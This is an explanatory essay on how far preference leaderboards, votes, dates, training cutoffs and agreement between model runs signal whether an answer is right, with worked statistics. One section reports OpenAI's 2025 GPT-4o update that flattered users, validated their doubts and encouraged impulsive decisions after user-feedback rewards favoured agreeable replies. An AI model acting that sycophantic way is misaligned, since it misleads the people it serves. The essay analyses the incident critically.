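The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. On November 22, 2026, the main text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

Simply counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a rating R. The difference between two ratings determines how often one should beat the other. On the scale that Arena uses, which comes from chess, the formula is:

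P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

With two models, the difference in ratings is also easy to calculate from the votes. If voters prefer A in 60 of 100 comparisons and there are no ties, the odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratings that best fit these votes put A 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70, points above B. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, C's rating is about 70 points below B's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. For hundreds of models, a computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

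凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's ratings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 22nd with 1,488. Another page from Arena gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,506 and IBM's small Granite 4.1 a rating of 1,306. The formula turns these gaps into expected votes:

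| Higher-rated model | Lower-rated model | Gap | Votes expected for the higher-rated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3 | 39 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Granite 4.1 | 200 | 76% |

Moving from 22nd place to first gains a model only about six more votes per hundred. Even the small IBM model, which costs less than 1/400 as much to use as Claude Fable 5, should win about one comparison in four.

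The ratings have margins of error, ±10 points for Carbon after 4,262 votes and ±5 for Argon after 27,193, so it isn't clear which one voters prefer. More votes would narrow these margins but, as in the jury theorem, wouldn't make the voters better at recognising a wrong answer.

### Why the score says little about one answer

A rating can't be converted into a percentage of right answers. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions. A voter may also be choosing between two wrong replies, and the better-written one still wins.

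A model's rating is also the same for every reply the model writes, so the rating can't help readers tell the right replies from the wrong ones (its likelihood ratio is 1). At best it improves the prior, by helping people choose a model that is more often right.

Even that guidance is rough, because models differ by subject. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth on the overall list in November 2026 but fifth on the separate list for software and IT questions from Arena (2026). For building web pages, 凤凰网 listed Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, fourth. Accuracy can also vary within a subject. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, GPT-3.5's replies were free of errors for 55% of popular questions but only 42% of rarely viewed ones. The average would have misled someone with an unusual problem, who is less likely to find an answer elsewhere.

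### Length, style and selective submission

Voters respond to things other than correctness. According to the course notes *LM Arena*, Arena found that a reply's length and number of citations influenced votes on answers that models had written using web search. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the site's ranking software, which has an extension for "style-controlled" leaderboards. The extension adds features of the two replies, such as their length, to the ranking formula and estimates how much each feature attracts votes. The model's rating is what remains after accounting for these effects. As with Stack Overflow votes, though, this adjustment can't fully separate a preference for long replies from the merits of a more thorough reply.

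Companies can also exploit the process by choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

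Picking the version with the best score raises a company's result even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories scored between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a difference of this size is unsurprising. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, luck alone would make the best score about 21 points too high on average.

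The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which had done about equally well in internal tests. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The experiment with identical copies is hard to dismiss on those grounds, though, since anyone can follow the arithmetic.

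Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several versions of a model before release. But if a score comes from votes on an unreleased model, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. The new votes should remove the advantage of luck, because a version that scored well by chance is unlikely to be as lucky again. The company still benefits from having picked the version whose manner voters like best.

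Companies can also train a model for that manner directly. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those that Arena's visitors ask. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Some of the gain may be real skill at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a higher rating as proof that a model is generally more reliable.

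Better statistics can't show whether the voters were fooled. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems, in which researchers calculated ratings from some of the votes and checked them against the rest. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. The models on Arena have very different numbers of comparisons, although Arena's software reweights the votes to compensate. But the test measures how well a rating system predicts other people's votes, so a system would pass just as well if the voters were consistently fooled.

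Persuasiveness and correctness both win votes on preference leaderboards, and a model's rating doesn't show how much each contributed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's replies are to typical users with typical questions. That goes a little too far, because some voters know the subject or run the code, and the programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues generally gave correct answers higher marks.

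### When ratings become training

A misguided vote on Stack Overflow changes an answer's score and position but not its text, whereas ratings used to train a language model can change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes several replies to a prompt, the developers' software scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, which may cover correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

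In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release.

One of the changes in the update was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user has stated something false, and the model could either correct it or agree:

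| Reply | Primary signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects the user | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The two signals are the same in the last two columns, and only their weights differ. With the heavier weight on feedback, training favours the false reply.

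OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

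Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the version to a small number of users and compared their reactions, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the version, which it later called the wrong decision.

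If people enjoy agreement, they will reward it both during training and when they try the resulting model. The two sets of ratings then share the same error, so the favourable user test was weaker evidence that the training had worked than it appeared. Stack Overflow votes have the same common-cause problem, and a larger user test would only have increased confidence in the flawed result. The expert testers were useful because they judged the replies against a description of how the model should behave, and not only by whether they enjoyed them. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about how a model behaves, even when the user test looks good.

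## Dates and whether an answer still holds

Votes and ratings describe an answer as it was when people judged it. An answer that deserved every upvote in 2011 may have stopped working since then, because the software or the law has changed. Readers therefore look at the date, but an answer has several dates, and readers easily run them together:

| Date | What it means | Whether Stack Overflow shows it |
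| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | When the author posted the answer | Yes |
| Last edited | When someone last changed the text, perhaps only to fix a typo | Yes |
| Last confirmed | When someone last tried the answer and found that it worked | Only if a comment mentions it |
| Applies to | The version or period for which the answer is right | Only if the author or a commenter mentions it |

A reader usually needs to know which version or period an answer applies to, and the other dates are rough substitutes for that. For example, of the two methods for removing duplicates from a Python list, the loop from 2009 works in both old and new versions of Python. The newer one-line method can return the items in the wrong order in Python 3.5 without any error message, so for a programmer who maintains an old system, only the older answer is right.

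An answer can also be out of date for everyone when it is posted. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a question about saving data in the C# language. One user suggested a component called SoapFormatter, and three minutes later another commented that it was obsolete and recommended BinaryFormatter. Microsoft has since withdrawn BinaryFormatter as well, because attackers can exploit it.

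A recent edit is weak evidence that anyone has reviewed the method. Matthews's earlier study of Stack Overflow, *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), found that only 20% of answers had ever been edited. The average similarity between versions was 0.94, where 1 means identical text.

In *keeping answers up to date a suggestion*, a Meta Stack Exchange user proposed letting selected members mark an old answer as up to date on a given day. The user doubted that reputation alone should qualify someone to do this, since an expert in C might "correct" a Java answer that was fine.

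### Counting out-of-date answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for out-of-date answers by searching Stack Overflow's public records up to August 2017 for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". To avoid discussions about obsolete software, they dropped cases where the same word appeared in the question or any of its answers. This left 52,177 answers with their comments. In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, and they concluded that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted.

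Some of these comments didn't say that an answer was obsolete. The researchers checked a random sample of 669 answers by hand and rejected 167, so the method's precision, the share of its hits that are genuine, was 75%. One rejected comment used "obsolete" to describe a value that another part of a program might change a moment later. Others only asked whether an answer was obsolete or predicted that it would become obsolete.

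The 58.4% includes these false hits. Out of every 100 hits, about 58 came on the first day and 25 were false. If all the false hits came on the first day, then only about 33 of the 75 genuine ones did, or 45%. If none did, the figure is about 58 out of 75, or 78%. Stray uses of these words are probably most common while people are still discussing a new answer, so the true figure is more likely to be below 58.4% than above it.

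A more serious problem is that the count includes only answers that someone has complained about. The asker and the people who wrote rival answers are usually paying attention in the first few hours, and in Zhang and colleagues' data, people who had already taken part in the discussion made 62% of the complaints. An answer that goes out of date six years later is counted only if a passing reader knows the newer method and bothers to comment.

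As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 answers are obsolete from the start and readers flag 60% of them on the first day, while another 4,000 become obsolete later and readers flag 10% of those. A search for complaints would find 1,000 answers, 60% of them flagged on the first day, even though only 20% of all the obsolete answers were obsolete from the start. The headline figure could therefore be accurate for flagged answers but far too high for obsolete answers as a whole.

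Most outdated answers also seem to get no comment saying so. Complaints were most common for answers about Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, but only 0.36% of those answers had one. Zhang and colleagues also checked 21,591 answers directly, without relying on complaints. These answers all mentioned RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, and half referred to an RFC that a newer one had replaced. Many of that half may still be good enough, since a new RFC can leave most of the old one unchanged, but users had updated only 5.7% of them to mention the replacement.

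Obsolete answers aren't always wrong. Of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand, 63.8% still worked for people with older software. One commenter described an answer as obsolete from version 3.0.0 of Rails, a framework for building websites. That comment is more useful than any date on the page, because readers can see from it that the answer works for Rails 2 but not for later versions.

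### What happens after a complaint

Zhang and colleagues expanded their sample to 669 confirmed cases. Users had updated the answer in 20.5% of them and posted a new answer in 6.3%. These changes took 118 days on average.

The researchers found no case in the collection where the asker had moved the acceptance tick after a complaint, although 44% of the answers, about 23,000, drew a complaint. A count of zero is surprising among so many answers, and the public records may not preserve every change. Still, it fits what is known about askers, who often don't come back once their problem is solved.

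The correction therefore often stays in the comments. In 44.8% of the confirmed cases, a comment gave an updated solution. Stack Overflow shows only a few comments under each answer until the reader asks for more. It gives priority to comments with higher scores, but according to *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019), 87.7% of comments have a score of zero, and ties go to the older comment. A recent warning that an answer is outdated can therefore be hidden while older, less useful comments are shown.

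More reassuringly, Zhang and colleagues found that 73.5% of the comments pointing out an obsolete answer were the top comment. But complaints from the first day dominate their data, and an early comment can more easily be the top one because there are few others. The figure is probably lower for answers that went out of date years later, where readers need the warning more.

Software can use corrections in the comments to update the answer. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that about a third of useful feedback on Stack Overflow goes unaddressed. An existing tool, SOUP, could update one piece of code in response to one comment. The paper's own tool, AUTOCOMBAT, has a language model revise both the code and the explanation, using the answer, all its comments and, if needed, the question.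 Bappon and colleagues compared the tool's revisions with human revisions of 790 answers and judged them close in quality to the human ones. Of 58 developers who tried the tool, 84.5% said they would adopt or recommend it.

However, the tool's instructions tell the model not to evaluate technical correctness, to make a requested change even if it looks wrong, and to follow the later comment when comments conflict. With the C# answer above, it would presumably replace SoapFormatter with BinaryFormatter. The automatic comparison with human revisions measured similarity in wording and meaning, so it doesn't show that the revised code runs. A reader who sees that AUTOCOMBAT has updated an answer knows that it now agrees with the comments, but not whether anyone has tested it.

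### Old answers have had longer to collect votes

A score is a running total in which a vote from 2010 counts as much as one from yesterday, so older answers have an advantage. Earlier answers to a question are also more likely to be accepted, perhaps because askers stop at the first one that works. In Matthews's 2014 study, the order in which answers arrived predicted acceptance better than their length or whether they contained code. About 65% of first answers were accepted, compared with 20% of fourth answers.

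The study included about 185,000 questions that received an answer more than 30 days after they were posted, and late answers outscored the early ones on only 13% of these questions. But the data ended in 2011, when Stack Overflow was less than three years old, so many of the late answers had had only a few months to collect votes.

Suppose an answer posted in 2010 gains 20 points a year until 2018, when a new software version makes it obsolete for most readers, and 5 points a year after that. A better answer posted in 2018 gains 20 points a year. The old answer's 160-point lead then shrinks by 15 points a year, so the better answer needs almost 11 years to overtake it. It would probably need longer in practice, because herding and a place at the top of the page bring the old answer extra votes.

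In *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, Reis, Maia and Dantas (2025) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, 776 Java questions with five Stack Overflow answers each and asked it to pick the most accurate answer to each question. In 343 cases it did not choose the answer that was both accepted and top-scoring. In 107 of those (31%), it chose an answer posted after the asker had accepted another. One of these dated from January 2017, while the accepted answer dated from 2008. After the newer answer appeared, it received one upvote and the older one received 41.

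Counting only the votes cast since both answers were available does not make the comparison fair, because readers still saw the older answer first. The older answer may also have been better. Two of the researchers rated the model's choices, and in 235 of the 343 disagreements they judged that the answer it chose solved the question with few or no changes. But they rated how well the answers addressed the questions and did not report running the code.

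In September 2021, after research for a project on outdated answers, staff announced on Meta Stack Exchange that Stack Overflow would no longer pin accepted answers to the top of the page. Other sites in the network could choose for themselves, and a list of their decisions shows 28 in favor of removing the pin and ten in favor of keeping it. Without the pin, a newer answer can rise above an accepted one, but it still has to overcome the older answer's head start in votes.

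Staff also announced on Meta Stack Exchange that Stack Overflow would get a "Trending" order, which would give recent votes more weight than old ones, as some users had suggested years earlier. The table applies a simple version of this idea, not Stack Overflow's actual formula, to the invented example by halving each vote's weight every year.

| Years after the better answer appears | Old answer, ordinary score | Better answer, ordinary score | Old answer, weighted score | Better answer, weighted score |
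| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 165 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 170 | 40 | 17 | 30 |
| 3 | 175 | 60 | 14 | 35 |

With weighting, the better answer moves ahead during the second year. But old votes also lose weight for answers that are still right, such as the Python loop. On a page with few visitors, two or three recent votes could then decide the order. A label showing which version an answer applies to would avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues report that Stack Overflow's staff were interested in such labels.

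### A cutoff dates the model

The closest thing to a date on a chatbot's answer is the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its developer added no more text to the training data. The cutoff applies to the model as a whole, so a model with a cutoff in 2026 can still repeat advice from 2009.

The stated cutoff can also be misleading about what the model learned. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the version of a source that a model's knowledge matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's *perplexity* on every version:

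perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token, given the tokens before it))

N is the number of tokens in the text. If a model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in two, it is 2. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on The Pile matched Wikipedia as it was in March 2020, the date of the copy in their training data. But the RedPajama models matched Wikipedia as it was in 2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Newly collected web data contained a lot of old text, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that removes duplicates had also missed copies that differed slightly, so the older versions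 could outnumber the recent one.

These models are now old, and developers may have become better at cleaning their data. More recent measurements still find stated cutoffs both earlier and later than the measured ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models with questions about dated events and found that reliable knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023. OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 according to *LLMLagBench* and June 2024 according to *Re-Search* (2026). When asked, the model gave September 2021, so asking a model for its cutoff is evidently a poor way to find it. The model also declined to answer only 32% of questions about events after the measured cutoff, up from 6% before it, so a reader can't assume that a model will refuse when its knowledge runs out.

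A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Re-Search* lists May 2025 as the cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, based on the developer's summary of the training data, but cites an audit that estimated July 2025.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) look for the end of a model's knowledge by asking it 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Where a model's accuracy falls from a steady level to a lower one, they define its boundary as the first month at the lower level. Their method allows the fall to take several months. When it does, a single cutoff date would make the end of the model's knowledge look sharper than it is. Both the boundary and how precisely they could locate it varied between models.

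The methods don't measure quite the same thing. A test for reliable knowledge tends to give an early date, because people have written less about the last few months before a cutoff than they eventually will. A test that detects any remaining knowledge gives a later one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) suggests using the model's release date as a firm upper limit on the cutoff, since most developers do not change a model after releasing it. This limit doesn't apply to newer information that the developer puts in the model's instructions or the model finds on the web.

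### Old facts in new answers

Even an accurate effective cutoff is only an average over many facts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small versions of OLMo2, an openly documented model with a cutoff around 2023, on 18 facts whose correct answer changes over time. It asked each question in three ways in case the wording affected the answers. The same model gave answers from different periods. Some answers were correct for 2023, others had been correct only in earlier years, and some had never been correct.

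*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *stale recall*, where a model gives an answer that used to be true, from *confabulation*, where it invents one. The difference matters to a reader checking the answer, because a search will usually find nothing to support an invented fact but may find many real pages that support a stale one, all written when it was true.

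Models can also combine information from different periods in a single sentence. An installation command might use a package's current name with an option that the developers removed five years earlier. A Stack Overflow answer from 2012 probably worked in 2012, but such a command may never have worked with any version, so knowing the date of each part would not be enough to fix it.

Chatbots that search the web can use pages newer than their training data, and readers may be able to open those pages and check their dates. But a new page may contain text copied from years earlier, as Cheng and colleagues found in newly collected web data. A basic retrieval system ranks pages by how closely their text matches the question, so an old page can rank as high as a new one.

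A designer can favor recent pages, for example by halving a page's match score for every year of its age. A three-year-old page with a match of 0.9 would drop to about 0.11 and rank below a new page with a match of 0.3. This makes sense for a question about who is prime minister, but it could hide the only useful page from someone who still runs Rails 2. Naming the version in the question should help, because pages that mention Rails 2 will match the question more closely.

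## Competing answers, from different people and from the same model

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is out of date can still compare it with another one. If the two contradict each other, the reader can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the subject. Suppose two people each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 49% of questions, both are wrong on 9%, and they disagree on the other 42%. When they agree, their answer has an 84% chance of being right (49 ÷ 58). When they disagree, each answer has only a 50% chance of being right, but a reader who saw just one of them would still put it at 70%.

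Readers can also test competing answers against each other. A third common way to remove duplicates from a Python list is to turn the list into a set and back, which doesn't preserve the order. Given the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the loop and the one-line method both return 3, 1, 2, while the set method usually returns 1, 2, 3. A programmer who runs all three will see that one differs, even without understanding why.

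The loop and the one-line method are different answers, but they don't contradict each other. Two answers are contradictory only if they can't both be right about the same situation. An answer for Rails 2 and another for Rails 4 may look incompatible and both be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates disagreements over matters of fact from differences of taste, such as which programming language is the most pleasant to use. Readers who treat every difference as a contradiction will distrust good answers.

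A page of answers can exaggerate how divided people are. Someone who agrees with an existing answer can upvote it and has little reason to post it again, so the people who write answers are probably those with something different to say.

Readers can also compare the reasons given for each answer. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who watches two experts argue and can't judge their technical claims. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though not conclusive, and warns that a quick, smooth manner may only show practice at debating. The warning applies strongly to chatbots, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, even when the objection is correct.

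### When agreement counts as evidence

Goldman objects to simply siding with the majority of experts, because some of them may only be repeating others. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, a rumour becomes no more credible when a second and a third person pass it on, if they all heard it from the same place.

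Goldman demonstrates this with likelihood ratios. Suppose that X makes a claim and Y agrees. The ratio for the two opinions together is:

[P(X makes the claim, if true) ÷ P(X makes the claim, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

The first bracket is the ratio for X alone, and the second is what Y adds. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and Y adds nothing. The same happens if Y repeats only 80% of what X says, true and false alike, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

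That could happen because Y reached the conclusion separately, for example through another experiment, or because Y started from X's answer and checked it. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. If the student never changes a right answer, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. The student's agreement then raises an answer's chance of being right from 70% to 82%. Copying can therefore add evidence, as long as the copier would sometimes have rejected a wrong answer.

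John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume the experts are independent and go by how many hold each view. Goldman answered that this is a poor default because the same third parties so often influence people in one field. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's objection is not true in general. He also argues that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption.

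Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who copy an answer may first have checked that their source is reliable, in which case their agreement is some evidence for the answer. Barnett replies that the useful information is that the source passed the check. If the reader already knows that a student vetted a classmate, learning that the student then copied the classmate's answer adds nothing. This seems right, but readers usually don't know in advance whom others have vetted, so Lackey's point can still hold.

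Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent without any copying. In his example, one person judges a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of others use its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. The one person says the chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Even if the millions have never met, their verdict is no stronger evidence than the one person's, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

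Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that this is a reason for experts to form some judgements without regard to their colleagues' opinions. An example is a doctor who sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and bases a second opinion only on the symptoms and test results. A chatbot user can imitate this by asking a second model, or asking again in a new chat, without pasting in the first answer.

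### Ten answers from one model

The easiest way to get a second answer from a language model is to run it again, since the software picks each word partly at random. Developers automate this with a method called *self-consistency*. They run the model perhaps ten or fifty times on the same question, extract the final answer from each reply, and keep the most common one. The share of replies that give this answer is the level of agreement. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that researchers introduced the method to make answers more accurate, and others later treated the agreement as a measure of confidence.

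Answers are easy to count when they are numbers or letters, but ordinary replies can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group replies by meaning before counting them. If a user asks ten times when the Eiffel Tower opened, the replies "1889" and "It opened to the public in 1889" count as the same answer because each implies the other. Another language model can make these comparisons.

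The last step is to calculate the *entropy* of the groups, a measure of how spread out the replies are. In the simplest version, p is the share of replies in a group and ln is the natural logarithm:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

For an invented set of replies in which seven give 1889, two give 1887 (when construction began) and one gives 1900, the sum is:

| Answer | Replies | Share (p) | −p × ln p |
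| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1887 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The result is 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten replies with the same meaning give 0, because ln 1 is 0, and ten with different meanings give the maximum of 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of the right date would also give 2.30. Entropy uses slightly more information than the level of agreement. If the three other replies had each given a different year, the agreement would still be 70%, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

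Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, to measure how well it separated wrong answers from right ones. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that doesn't group answers by meaning. The models date from 2023, but the comparison is still good evidence that differences in meaning are more informative than differences in wording.

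### Why all ten can be wrong

The formula does not take into account which answer is correct. The entropy would still be 0.80 if seven of the ten replies had said 1887 and two had said 1889, and it would be 0 if all ten had said 1887.

A model can also easily give the same wrong answer ten times, because the runs share the same training and differ only in the random choice of words. If that training has left the model with a 98% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, ten runs will all give it 82% of the time (0.98^10). The runs resemble Barnett's chicken experts, who share a method. Another hundred runs would give a more precise estimate of the 98% but no further evidence about the Eiffel Tower.

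Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for a narrower problem, *confabulation*, by which they mean wrong answers that are also arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model with no stable answer may produce incompatible answers on different runs, which semantic entropy detects. A misconception that the model repeats every time is a different kind of error. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a safety gate in clinics, but such a gate would miss a wrong dose that the model gives consistently.

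How often this matters depends on the model and the questions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It got all ten answers right on 48.2% of the questions and none right on 36.5%. For some of the questions it always got wrong, it will have given ten different answers, which entropy would flag. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, but this comes from counting how many were correct, and a reader without the answer key can only count how many agree.

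Ding's study measures agreement itself. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question, producing 265,000 replies. One question set was GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The table shows the results for this set when at least 80% of the replies agreed. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

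| Model | Most common answer right, all questions | Questions with high agreement | Most common answer right, high agreement | Likelihood ratio of high agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |

The largest model showed high agreement on most of its right answers and most of its wrong ones, so high agreement raised the chance of being right by only four percentage points. The smaller model's answers agreed less often, and their agreement was a better sign that they were right. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

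On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave confident wrong answers to every participant who tried it, even though they had written their own prompts, so luck does not explain these errors. Ding acknowledges that a few may be mistakes in the answer key. Others came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer through every ordering on only 56% of them, and the mini model on 35%. Both models rarely chose D, whatever it contained. Fifty runs with the options in one order can't reveal this bias, but a user can check for it by changing the order or the wording between runs.

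The best models now get far more of these questions right than these models do, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's models are wrong. But the results still show that agreement can become less informative as a model becomes more consistent.

### Asking several models

Models from different companies have different training and weights, so their agreement should be better evidence. How much better depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

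*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

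Faulty answer keys could explain part of that last finding. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same error, and such cases make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. Popular misconceptions in the training text are another likely cause, and of the two, only misconceptions mislead a reader.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. In an invented example, two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and they pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%. They agree on the right answer 64% of the time, so their agreement is right in 98% of cases. If they instead tend to fail on the same questions, both might be wrong on 12% and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They would then share a wrong answer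 on 7.2% of questions and a right one on 72%. About one in 11 of their shared answers would be wrong, compared with one in 50 if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The formula uses the number of models, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

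As the correlation between nine models rises from 0 to 1, their combined value falls from nine independent votes to one. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6.

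All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity is still a useful sign, since the panel's majority was right on only 72.0% of items overall. Some of these items are open to interpretation, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

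A majority vote may do no better than one good model. Kohli's best single model matched the panel on this task and beat it on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models, whose majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select that answer because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. However, a reader has to know which model is best to follow it instead of the vote.

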